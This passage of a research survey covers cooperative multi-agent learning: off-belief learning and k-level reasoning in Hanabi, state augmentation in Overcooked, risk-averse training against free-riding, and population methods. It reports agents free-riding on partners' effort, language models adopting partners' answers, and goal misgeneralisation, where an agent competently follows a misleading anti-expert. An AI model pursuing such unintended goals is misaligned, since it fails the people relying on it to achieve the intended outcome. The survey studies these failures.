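If Alice hints at random, she is equally likely to give the hint in both cases, and the probability stays at 30%.

In self-play, Alice's way of hinting and Bob's way of reading hints develop together, so they can settle on any code. Off-belief learning fixes the reading in advance. It takes a base policy π₀ and trains a new policy π₁ as if all past moves had come from π₀ and all future moves will come from π₁. The value of a situation is then

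V(h) = E[V₁(τ)], with τ drawn from B₀(h)

Here h is everything the agent has seen and done, and τ is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. B₀(h) is the belief that would be correct if everyone had followed π₀, and V₁(τ) is the expected return if everyone follows π₁ from that point on. At level 1, π₀ chooses at random among the legal moves, so a hint conveys only its literal meaning. The agents still learn to give useful hints, because they can expect their partners to use the facts well.

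Hu and colleagues demonstrate this in a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or off, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too, which lowers the reward by 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can then guess the pet, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or end the game for a reward of 0.5.

Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10 with their training partners. About half the runs learn the opposite code, so agents from different runs earn either 10 or −10, depending on whether their codes match. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he takes the 0.5 instead. Using the light is therefore worth 0.5 to Alice, while ending the game is worth 1 and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Agents from every run remove the barrier and earn 5 with partners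 from any other run.

Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has exactly one solution for a given base policy π₀ and a given amount of randomness in the agent's choices. The argument works backward from the last move, where the belief depends only on π₀ and the value of each action is therefore fixed. A formula turns these values into probabilities and gives equally good actions the same probability. This fixes the values one move earlier, and the same reasoning continues back to the start of the game. Separate training runs should therefore reach the same policy, apart from errors in learning.

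The proof requires players to take turns. In a one-round game with simultaneous moves, there are no past moves to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Designers can put the moves in order and hide the first move from the second player, but the order may affect the result. This would still not solve the lever game, because the second player would treat the first player's choice as random. As with high-entropy training, both players would pass over the 0.9 lever and rarely choose the same one.

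### Building conventions level by level

In Hanabi there are too many possible situations to calculate the solution exactly, so Hu and colleagues approximate it with neural networks:

1. One network learns to predict a player's hidden hand from games played by the base policy.
2. While training the new policy, the program uses this network at each turn to draw a hand that the acting agent might hold.
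3. The program makes a copy of the game with this imagined hand, carries out the agent's move there and lets the partner reply with the current version of the new policy.
4. The agent learns the value of its move from the copy. The real game continues separately and supplies the next situation.

Level 2 repeats the process with level 1 as the base policy. Level-1 agents tend to share useful facts about useful cards, so a level-2 agent can infer more from a hint than its literal content. It can also infer that a partner who passes up a move that looks good can probably see a reason against it. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. The agents thus regain conventions, but these develop from a base that all the training runs share.

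The table gives the 2021 scores for two-player Hanabi, averaged over five training runs per method. Color Bot and Rank Bot are separately trained agents that mostly use colour hints and number hints, respectively, to tell a partner what to play. Clone Bot, a stand-in for human players, was trained to imitate games from an online platform.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot |
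|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 22.81 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 10.83 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 15.99 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 20.68 | 15.61 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents scored nearly 21 points with strangers while relying almost entirely on grounded information. They knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. Each further level improved the cross-play score and the score with Clone Bot. The score also kept rising with Color Bot, which had similar habits. With Rank Bot, which had different habits, the score peaked at level 2 and then fell slightly. Other-play's high score with Rank Bot is not a fair comparison, because Rank Bot came from one of the five other-play runs.

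High-entropy training has since surpassed these cross-play scores. The 0.34-point gap at level 4 was also measured using runs of the same code, and Wolski and colleagues leave open whether off-belief learning would be as robust as other-play if separate teams implemented it. Small errors can also build up from level to level. In the pet game, the higher levels began to differ between runs, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise in situations that were rare in training.

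### K-level reasoning

Off-belief learning resembles k-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural economics in which level 0 acts at random and each higher level is a best response to the level below. The important difference is that a level-1 agent in k-level reasoning expects its partner to keep acting at random in the future, so it has no reason to give a helpful hint. In the pet game, it ends the game for 1 point. In Hanabi, level 1 of k-level reasoning scored about 4 points in self-play, compared with 20.92 for level 1 of off-belief learning.

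When Hu and colleagues developed other-play in 2020, they also tried k-level reasoning, but it did not produce high cross-play scores in Hanabi. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to the order of training. The earlier version trained one level for a fixed time, froze it and then trained the next. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at once, regularly giving each level the latest copy of the level below. The table compares the level-5 agents from the two versions.

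| Partner of the level-5 agent | Levels trained one after another | Levels trained together |
|---|---|---|
| The level-4 agent it trained with | 22.77 | 23.47 |
| Level-4 agents from other runs | 17.04 | 23.16 |
| Level-5 agents from other runs | 17.17 | 22.14 |
| Clone Bot | 13.03 | 15.86 |

When the levels were trained one after another, the level-5 agent learned the habits of one frozen partner. It lost all three lives in 0.4% of games with that partner but in about 20% of games with level-4 agents from other runs, although the second figure varied widely between runs. In over 90% of these failures, the agent had reached a situation that its training had not covered, and it predicted a positive return for the fatal play and negative returns for safe moves.

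Training the levels together avoids most of this because the partner keeps changing. Early in training its moves are close to random, so the agent above it meets more varied situations and can't rely on precise signals, which makes private codes less useful, as in high-entropy training. Cui and colleagues checked the effect on signals by training a network to infer hidden cards from a level-1 agent's moves. The network did worse when the moves came from many stages of the agent's training than when they all came from the finished agent.

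Cui and colleagues also trained a final agent as a best response to the whole set of levels, weighted towards the top two. It scored 23.29 with strangers, close to off-belief learning, and its training did not require replaying moves with imagined hands. They report a record score of 16.59 with Clone Bot, ahead of 16.00 for off-belief learning. But the off-belief learning paper reports 16.76 for its level-4 agents, so the ranking depends on which figure one uses.

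### The convention gap

A low cross-play score suggests that agents rely on conventions, but it does not identify them. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed a more direct measure for Hanabi. For every card played, they calculate the probability that the play would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compare the average with what happened:

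convention gap = predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

In one of their examples, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Excluding the cards in view, eight copies remain possible: one each of red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one each of blue 2 and 5, and two of blue 4. Three of the eight would fit, so the predicted failure rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players make eight plays with this risk and only one fails, the actual failure rate is 12.5% and the convention gap is 62.5 − 12.5 = +50 percentage points.

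*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) used the measure to compare off-belief agents with people. The human data came from 425 games on an online platform whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. The level-5 agent came with the software released for off-belief learning, but the original paper did not report on it.

| Players | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (percentage points) |
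|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| Humans | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

Higher-level agents played cards that looked much riskier on literal information but failed less often than level-1 agents. Humans took the greatest apparent risks and had the largest gap. A second set of human games, from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, showed a similar gap of +27.62 points. A larger gap does not necessarily mean greater skill, since the people in the first set scored an average of 18.52 per game, compared with about 24 for level 5.

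Fukushima and Puphal stress that treating the gap as a sign of convention is an interpretation. A partner who simply prefers to hint playable cards also creates a gap, even without any agreement about what hints mean. Fukushima and colleagues produced a gap of up to +15.5 points by pairing such a partner with a simple program that plays whichever card the latest hint pointed to. A small gap can also be misleading, because an agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe has a gap of exactly zero, however informative its partner's hints could have been. The argument that the gap reflects convention is based on its steady rise from level to level and the particular situations where it appears.

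At level 5, about three quarters of the gap came from cards played immediately after a colour hint identified them. A colour hint does not reveal a card's number, so the predicted failure rate for these plays was 41.1%, but only 0.8% failed. The agents had in effect learned that a colour hint means "play this card". People had almost the same gap in this situation, +40.9 points compared with the agents' +40.3.

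The gap was also large, at +22.1 points, among pairs with one recorded game together and at most two recorded games per player. This suggests that the players had learned a system before they met. They seem to work with strangers because they share many conventions, unlike level-1 agents, which need almost none to do so.

### Indirect hints

People and agents differed most clearly in their use of hints that point to one card but lead the partner to play another. The human community teaches one such convention, the finesse, in which the partner plays a card from an agreed position in the hand. In 193 cases, a person played a card that no hint had ever pointed to, immediately after a colour hint about a different card. Based only on the literal information available, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

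For all cards played right after a colour hint to another card, the gap was +61.3 points for people and +13.7 for level 5. Such plays made up 2.64% of human plays and 0.28% of level 5's. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may explain the difference. Off-belief learning gives a hint only the meaning it would have if the level below had given it. If no lower level uses a hint about one card to signal another, the next level has no such convention to build on. They did not test this explanation by training a different kind of agent.

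Imitation can also miss these rare conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained an agent to copy 1,700 human games and paired it with level 5. It learned to play newly drawn cards after a colour hint, with a gap of +59.9 points. For indirect colour hints its gap was −5.7, and the margin of error was wide but excluded the human value. Clone Bot learned from about 209,000 games, so it may have learned more of these conventions, but a good score with a human proxy doesn't show that an agent understands every human convention.

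### The cost of blocking conventions

To measure how much the agents depended on their conventions, Fukushima and Puphal blocked certain plays by level-5 agents. Whenever an agent's preferred move was a play of the targeted kind, the program made it take its next-best move. Every test used the same 1,000 decks. Because blocking any frequent move disrupts a game, they also blocked random plays equally often for comparison.

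One set of tests divided level 5's plays into 105 narrow categories, using details such as which hints a card had received and where it sat in the hand. The category that contributed most to the gap covered 12.6% of all plays. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points per game. Random blocking lowered it by 0.27, so the convention itself accounted for only 0.12 points, which could be due to chance. Blocking the eight categories that contributed most, one at a time, lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. When only one category was blocked, the agents could still use the information in another situation.

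In a broader test, Fukushima and Puphal prevented both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint had pointed it out, and the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later. The share of plays that used cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap for those plays nearly tripled. When the researchers banned playing any card known only by its colour, the agents could no longer delay the play, and the score fell by 5.77 points.

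With that ban, the level-5 agents scored about 18 points, fewer than the 21 that level-1 agents score with almost no conventions. Part of the loss is probably because the level-5 agents were never trained to play without these moves. The original cross-play scores give a better estimate of how much conventions add, because the agents at each level were trained to play that way. Agents paired with unfamiliar partners scored 20.85 at level 1 and 23.76 at level 4, so the extra information that conventions carry added about 3 points.

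This extra information helps only if the partner's hints support it. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level 5 with level 1, the pair averaged 19.33 points, below the 21.09 that level 1 averaged with a copy of itself. Cards that level 5 played immediately after a colour hint failed 13.3% of the time when the hint came from level 1, compared with about 1% when it came from another level-5 agent. Levels 2 to 5 worked together much better, scoring close to what the lower-level agent scored with a copy of itself. This is consistent with each of these levels keeping most of the conventions of the one below.

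## Failures that do not come from clashing conventions

Two agents from different training runs can do badly together even when neither uses a private convention. Gessler and colleagues list three sources of a gap between self-play and cross-play performance. A training run may produce a poor policy, a good policy may fail in situations it did not encounter in training, or two good policies may follow incompatible conventions. Other researchers describe agents that leave the work to their partner and agents that have learned to follow their partner wherever it goes. Preventing arbitrary symmetry breaking can help with incompatible conventions but not necessarily with the other problems, so a designer needs to know which problem caused a low score.

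### Unfamiliar situations

Gessler and colleagues isolate brittleness in the Button Game, a variation on the pet game from off-belief learning. Bob again has to guess which pet Alice sees, with the same rewards for his guess. This time Alice presses one of N buttons, and one of 2N light bulbs comes on where Bob can see it. With buttons and bulbs numbered from 0, the bulb that lights up is number

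2a + b

where a is Alice's button and b is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Button 0 lights bulb 0 or 1, and button 3 lights bulb 6 or 7. Whatever Alice presses, an even bulb means a cat and an odd bulb means a dog. The two players therefore need no convention. Bob only has to learn the rule about even and odd numbers.

Self-play gives Bob little reason to learn what all the bulbs mean. Once his training partner has settled on button 3, he sees almost nothing but bulbs 6 and 7, so he only needs to know what those two mean. An Alice from another run may press button 0 and light a bulb he has hardly ever seen. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs this way, and the agents succeeded with their own partners but failed with new ones. They also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob had to deal with every bulb, and he scored perfectly with all the Alices.

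The range of situations that an agent has met in training is called its state coverage. To find out how much it matters in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per layout with ordinary self-play and ten more with a procedure they call state augmentation:

1. Pair every agent with every other and let them play a number of games without learning.
2. Save every tenth state of these games in a shared pool. A state records where the cooks are, what they hold and what is on the counters and in the pots.
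3. Train each agent in self-play, starting each episode from a state drawn at random from the pool.
4. Empty the pool and repeat, for ten rounds in all, with the same total amount of training as the ordinary agents.

The agent therefore has to continue from situations that unfamiliar partners would create, but it always works with its own training partner. The table shows the average scores.

| Layout | Self-play, ordinary | Cross-play, ordinary | Self-play, augmented | Cross-play, augmented |
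|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts had almost no gap. The procedure nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and reduced it from 104 points to 44 in Counter Circuit. Many ordinary pairs in Counter Circuit scored low and some failed completely, but no pair of augmented agents failed completely.

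Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the gap in Overcooked, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. A method can raise its cross-play score just by showing agents more situations. The results do suggest that a better cross-play score in Overcooked is weak evidence that a method prevents arbitrary conventions. This caution applies to much of the research on cooperation with humans, which has relied heavily on the game.

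The table gives less support to the stronger claim that state coverage nearly closes the gap in every layout. In Coordination Ring, 71 of the gap's 118 points remain, partly because some augmented agents discovered faster routines, which also raised the self-play score. The augmented agents scored 198 with strangers, only slightly below the original self-play score of 214. The rest of the gap could come from incompatible routines, from pairing fast agents with slow ones, or from situations still missing from the pool, and the experiment does not separate these possible causes.

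The test was also favourable because the partners in the final test had helped to create the training situations. An eleventh agent from outside the group might create different situations. Unfamiliar situations also caused most of the failures that Cui and colleagues examined in another game, Hanabi.

### Tests for rare situations

A gap close to zero doesn't show that agents can handle unusual situations. In Cramped Room, ordinary agents scored as well with strangers as with their training partners. But when Gessler and colleagues played this layout with agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, they could stop the agents from working by leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion. If separately trained agents seldom leave plates lying around, pairing them with each other will not reveal this weakness.

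Researchers had looked for such failures before. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check a program on particular difficult inputs. Each of their tests puts an Overcooked agent in a situation where any person could tell what it should do. They wrote three kinds:

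- Tests of unusual states, such as a finished soup left on a counter. The agent should pick it up and deliver it, whoever the partner is.
- Tests of unusual partners, such as one who insists on delivering a soup while the agent blocks the way. The agent should move.
- Tests that involve memory, such as a partner who has stopped playing. The agent should notice this over time and take over the partner's tasks.

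None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. To check that the tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues also tried a hand-designed planning program, which passed 86% of the first kind, 95% of the second and 75% of the third, the memory tests. The last figure is surprising because the program has almost no memory. It suggests that an agent can pass many of the memory tests without any.

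Knott and colleagues found that average reward was a poor guide to the test results. When they started training episodes from states that had occurred in games between people, the agents passed more tests but earned a lower average reward. A designer who looked only at the reward would have rejected the change. Trials with people would not have easily shown whether the change helped either, because human players in the researchers' early experiments varied so much that detecting a difference would have required a very large sample. However, the tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

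### What OvercookedV2 adds

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that wide state coverage would not be enough. Each cook sees only the area within a set distance. The team must cook a randomly chosen recipe, and only a cook near the recipe sign can see which one. If the recipe were always the same, agents could learn a fixed sequence of moves, and hiding the sign would make no difference. A wrong delivery can subtract 20 points, so scores can fall below zero.

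The new layouts come in three types, each with a simple and a harder version:

- In Grounded Coordination, one cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, but this costs points. Self-play agents avoid the cost with a private signal, such as an ingredient placed on a certain counter.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. Strangers can use this feedback to work out a signal during the game.
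- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The second cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that the first one puts in the pot.

The table gives the scores for the three simple versions, averaged over ten training runs per method.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play agents, with training partner | Same agents, with strangers | State-augmented agents, with strangers | Other-play agents, with strangers |
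|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 |

In the first two layouts, state augmentation left the agents with negative scores because, as recordings of the games show, they placed ingredients on counters as signals that strangers did not understand. The strangers then stood still or kept delivering the wrong soup. Scores in these layouts varied widely between pairs, with standard deviations of about 100 points for the self-play and augmented agents. Agents trained by a fourth method, with a population of partners, scored 46 with strangers in Grounded Coordination but only 6 and 1 in the other two layouts.

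Demo Cook is a partial exception. State augmentation tripled the score with strangers there and did much better than other-play, so unfamiliar situations still account for a good part of that gap. Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well in Grounded Coordination, because it would teach agents to use the button, and to struggle where agents have to invent a signal during play. They did not test either prediction.

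### Leaving the work to the partner

In standard Overcooked, walking to the onions costs a cook nothing except time. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study what happens when effort has a price. Player i receives

uᵢ = R(a₁, …, a_N) − cᵢ(aᵢ)

where R is a reward that all N players share, aᵢ is the player's own action and cᵢ is a cost that only this player pays. The private cost turns a common-payoff game into a mixed-motive one, since each player would prefer someone else to do the work. A player who benefits from the others' effort while contributing little is free-riding.

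In their smallest example, two players each decide whether to work. If at least one works, both receive 1, and a player who works loses 0.4. Each player's own payoff is then as follows:

| | The partner works | The partner does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent works** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **The agent does not work** | 1 | 0 |

Two agents that learn together can settle into a stable arrangement where one always works and the other never does. Neither gains by changing alone, because the worker's payoff would drop from 0.6 to 0 and the free-rider's from 1 to 0.6. If two free-riders from different runs then meet, nobody works and both get 0. If two workers meet, both work although one would have been enough, and each gets 0.6. In a table of cross-play scores, this produces a checkerboard of good and bad pairings.

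A free-rider also does badly with a partner who tries to help but is less able. Suppose the partner completes the task with probability q. Not working then earns q on average, while working always earns 0.6, so the agent should work whenever q is below 0.6. With a training partner that always succeeds, q is 1, and the agent never has to learn when to work. It may also be unable to do the task itself, because it has had little practice.

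### Strategic risk aversion

Qu and colleagues' remedy is to train each agent as if its partner might behave somewhat worse than usual. They call this strategic risk aversion, because the risk comes from other players' choices, not from chance events in the environment. A risk-averse player values a strategy x, when its partner uses strategy y, at

U^τ(x, y) = min over p of [ U(x, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, y) ]

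U is the ordinary expected payoff, and p is an imagined strategy for the partner. KL(p, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p departs from the partner's actual strategy, and is zero if the two are the same. The minimum is over p, so it is reached at the imagined strategy that does the most damage after a penalty for being unrealistic. τ sets the degree of risk aversion. When τ is close to 0, the penalty for any departure is so large that the formula gives the ordinary expected payoff. As τ grows, the formula approaches the worst-case payoff.

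If the partner in the working game works 90% of the time, an agent that doesn't work can expect 0.9, more than the 0.6 it would get by working. For τ = 1, the most damaging imagined partner works about 77% of the time, and the formula gives not working a value of 0.84. For τ = 5, the imagined partner works only 6% of the time, and that value falls to 0.45. Working is still worth 0.6 because its payoff doesn't depend on the partner, so a sufficiently risk-averse agent does the work itself.

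Qu and colleagues prove a limit on how unequal effort can be in two-player games where both players have the same options and costs and keep their choices slightly random. Once τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and the amount of randomness, the players' expected costs differ by at most δ in any stable arrangement. This does not guarantee that the players work hard, since two players who both do nothing also have equal costs.

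A second example shows when risk aversion increases effort. Two robots push an object that needs a total force of ā to reach its target. Their shared reward is −½(a₁ + a₂ − ā)², which is highest when the forces add up to ā, and each robot pays ½aᵢ² for its own force. Without risk aversion, each robot pushes until a little more force would cost it as much as it gains from the shared reward. This happens when

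ā − a₁ − a₂ = a₁

and, since the robots are alike, each pushes with ā/3. Together they fall a third short of the target. A risk-averse robot prepares for a partner that pushes less, so it pushes harder. The average force at equilibrium is

ā / (3 − τε/2)

where ε is the strength of an entropy bonus that keeps the forces slightly random. (The main text of the paper has τε in place of τε/2, but the equations in its appendix lead to the version given here.) Risk aversion has an effect only together with some randomness, because the formula allows no departure from a partner who is perfectly predictable. The table shows the results for three values of τε, leaving out a constant loss from the randomness itself.

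| τε | Force from each robot | Total force | Payoff to each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33ā | 0.67ā | −0.111ā² |
| 1 | 0.40ā | 0.80ā | −0.100ā² |
| Close to 2 | 0.50ā | 1.00ā | −0.125ā² |

Some risk aversion leaves both robots better off because it makes them push harder, and each had been pushing less than was good for the pair, but with too much, the extra effort takes more from their payoffs than it adds. Qu and colleagues prove that the shared reward always rises with τ in games of this form, while τ is below the point where the formula breaks down. They call this a free lunch, but in the table the players' own payoffs rise only up to a point.

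### Experiments with unseen partners

Finding the most damaging partner exactly would be far too slow in a large game. Qu and colleagues' training method, strategically risk-averse policy optimisation (SRPO), therefore gives every agent an adversary, a second policy that learns alongside it and takes its partner's place in practice. The adversary gets more reward when the agent does badly, but is penalised for departing from what the real partner would do. The penalty addresses an objection that Knott and colleagues had raised to adversarial training in cooperative games. Without limits, an adversary in Overcooked could stand in front of the serving counter and keep the score at zero, which would teach the agent nothing.

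Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with IPPO, the standard algorithm that Forkel and colleagues had used in Hanabi. They first trained 30 pairs of agents with each method in a simplified kitchen on a five-by-five grid. Both agents received 1 point when either picked up an onion and 10 when either put one in the pot. Each agent lost 0.2 points for every move it made and 2 for a collision. In every IPPO run, one agent learned to avoid moving while its partner did the work, and the cross-play scores formed the expected checkerboard. SRPO agents shared the work, scored higher with their training partners and did about as well with strangers. Free-riding persisted at low values of τ and disappeared at higher ones.

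In the second game, Tag, two chasers try to catch a runner and share the reward. IPPO chasers scored slightly higher than SRPO chasers in training, but much lower with an unfamiliar partner or against an unfamiliar runner. SRPO chasers lost little in either case. Qu and colleagues describe the IPPO policies as free-riding here too. But since the chasers share the reward and face no separate penalty for effort, an idle chaser gains nothing by leaving the work to its partner. A division of roles that happened to work in training explains its passivity better than a conflict of interest does.

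Stronger entropy bonuses, which work well in Hanabi, did not produce agents that cooperated reliably with strangers in the kitchen game or in Tag. Randomness makes a partner less predictable, but it doesn't remove the incentive to leave the work to the partner. In a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers, SRPO's performance dropped less than IPPO's when agents met strangers, in both two-player and four-player games. This comparison is less convincing because both methods used an entropy coefficient of 0.001, a tenth of the low setting in Forkel and colleagues' experiments. Qu and colleagues varied the coefficient only in the other two games, so they did not show that SRPO beats IPPO with a well-chosen coefficient in Hanabi.

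In the last experiment, two language models each answered a primary-school mathematics problem. In two further rounds, each received both previous answers and could revise its own. Qu and colleagues used each method to train four small Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They then paired trained models of different sizes and counted a problem as solved only if both final answers were correct. They also paired each trained model with an untrained partner, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and counted only the trained model's answers.

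| Pairing | IPPO | SRPO | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 0.6B, both correct | 60.5% | 62.2% | +1.7 |
| 0.5B and 3B, both correct | 65.1% | 68.6% | +3.5 |
| 0.5B and 4B, both correct | 84.6% | 87.3% | +2.7 |
| 0.6B and 3B, both correct | 57.3% | 61.6% | +4.3 |
| 0.6B and 4B, both correct | 71.1% | 84.8% | +13.7 |
| 3B and 4B, both correct | 70.9% | 73.2% | +2.3 |
| 0.5B with Llama | 37.8% | 40.5% | +2.7 |
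| 0.6B with Llama | 58.7% | 67.1% | +8.4 |
| 3B with Llama | 55.2% | 63.2% | +8.0 |
| 4B with Llama | 90.1% | 91.7% | +1.6 |

SRPO did better in all ten comparisons, but most of the differences are small, and Qu and colleagues give no margins of error. They present the experiment as a proof of concept. In their training records, the two methods differed in accuracy after the discussion but not in the first answers, which suggests that SRPO changed how the models used each other's answers rather than how well they solved problems alone. The experiment did not penalize effort, so it tests reliance on a partner's answers more than free-riding.

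The smallest model's results clearly show that reliance. After SRPO training, it must have been right at least 87.3% of the time when paired with the 4B model, since both answers had to be correct for the pair to succeed, but it was right only 40.5% of the time with Llama. It seems largely to have adopted its partner's answers, and risk-averse training did little to change this.

### Following the wrong partner

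An agent that copies a reliable partner can earn as much reward as one that understands the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent for which such copying became a serious problem. Another research group had trained it to visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a three-dimensional world. The order changed from episode to episode, and the agent was not told it at the start. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one, and it could see the rewards it had received so far.

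In some training episodes, the world also contained an expert, a simple program that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the order and carry on alone if the expert disappeared. The agent received no reward specifically for following, but it was also trained to predict where the expert was, which may have made following easier to learn.

For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and lost reward at one sphere after another. The agent's observations included these losses, so it could have noticed them and started to explore, but it kept following the anti-expert. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

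Shah and colleagues contrast this with a failure of skill. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. With the anti-expert, it still avoided obstacles and kept up with its partner. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 in this world, whereas competent pursuit of the wrong spheres earns a large negative score. They call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when a system in a new situation

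- still has the capabilities it would need for the intended goal,
- does not act in a way that achieves that goal, and
- acts in a way that achieves some other goal, which also fitted its behaviour in training.

The definition concerns only behaviour. The agent need not represent a goal internally or want anything, and the reward need not contain a mistake. While the expert was present, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" led to the same moves and the same reward, so which one the agent learned depended on the learning algorithm and on chance.

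The best-known example of the problem involves no partner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level, because the coin had always been there in training. In the sphere world, the reliable partner played the same role as the coin's fixed position.

The choice of remedy depends on whether the agent lacks skill or has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that improvements which usually help an agent in new situations can be useless or harmful if it has the wrong goal, since it will pursue that goal more competently. A better navigator, for example, would follow the anti-expert more closely. State augmentation would not help either if every added situation still includes a trustworthy partner, because following would remain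 the right move in all of them.

The agent needs training situations in which the two goals require different moves. Shah and colleagues showed in the coin game that a little of this variety can help a lot. Agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. For the sphere world, the agent's original developers suggested training with a wider range of partners, so that the agent would learn when to follow and when not to. Shah and colleagues repeated the suggestion but did not test it on this agent.

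The experiment is limited evidence of how common such failures are. Shah and colleagues designed many of their other examples to produce the effect, though they found this one in an agent others had built for a different purpose. The agent was also rewarded only for its own visits, so it was learning from its partner more than working with it. But agents trained in self-play also practise with a partner that is competent and has no reason to mislead them, and their training does not reward them for checking whether the partner is right. Adding unreliable partners to the training would give them a reason to check, provided the designers can anticipate how a future partner might be wrong.

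## Training with varied partners and environments

An agent that practises only with a copy of itself never has to deal with a partner who plays differently or badly. Population-based training gives the agent many partners instead. It looks for

π\* = arg max E[J(π, μ)]

where J is again the expected return of a pair and E is the average over partners μ, drawn from a set of policies called the partner population. The self-play objective gave an agent no credit for working with anyone else, and this one does. How much it helps with strangers depends on which partners are in the population.

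### Partners that learn together

The simplest way to get a population is to train several agents at the same time in random pairs. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* calls this population play and argues that it pushes agents towards the same way of playing in common-payoff games.

A small example shows why. Ten agents each pull a left or a right lever, and a pair earns 1 if both pull the same one. Suppose six agents pull left and four pull right. An agent that pulls right matches three of its nine partners, for an average of 0.33. If it switched to left, it would match six of them and earn 0.67. An agent that already pulls left earns 0.56 and would drop to 0.44 by switching. The agents on the right therefore switch to left, and each switch increases what the remaining ones would earn by following. Training ends with all ten agents pulling left, so a newcomer trained with all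 ten learns no more about conventions than it would from one of them. A second population that started with a majority on the right would end up all pulling right.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), the method proposed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, keeps the partners apart while they learn. In Overcooked it works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents in separate self-play runs that differ only in their random seed.
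2. Save three versions of each agent, called checkpoints: the untrained network, the version that first reached half of the final reward, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners.
3. Freeze all of them, so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. The new agent approaches a best response to the pool as a whole.

Freezing a partner, so that it stops learning, means the new agent has to do all the adjusting. A partner that was still learning would also adjust to the new agent's habits.

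Partners trained from different seeds can follow different conventions. Since the 32 runs never interact, some may learn to pass an oncoming cook on the left and others on the right. Using checkpoints from each run also varies the partners' skill, since an untrained partner moves at random and a half-trained one is slow and makes mistakes. The checkpoints require no extra training because the self-play runs pass through these stages anyway.

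The FCP experiments included versions that left out the checkpoints or varied the size of the partners' neural networks and whether they had memory. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per 540-step game across five layouts.

| Partner in the test | FCP | FCP without earlier checkpoints | FCP with varied networks | Varied networks, without earlier checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
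| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Unseen self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

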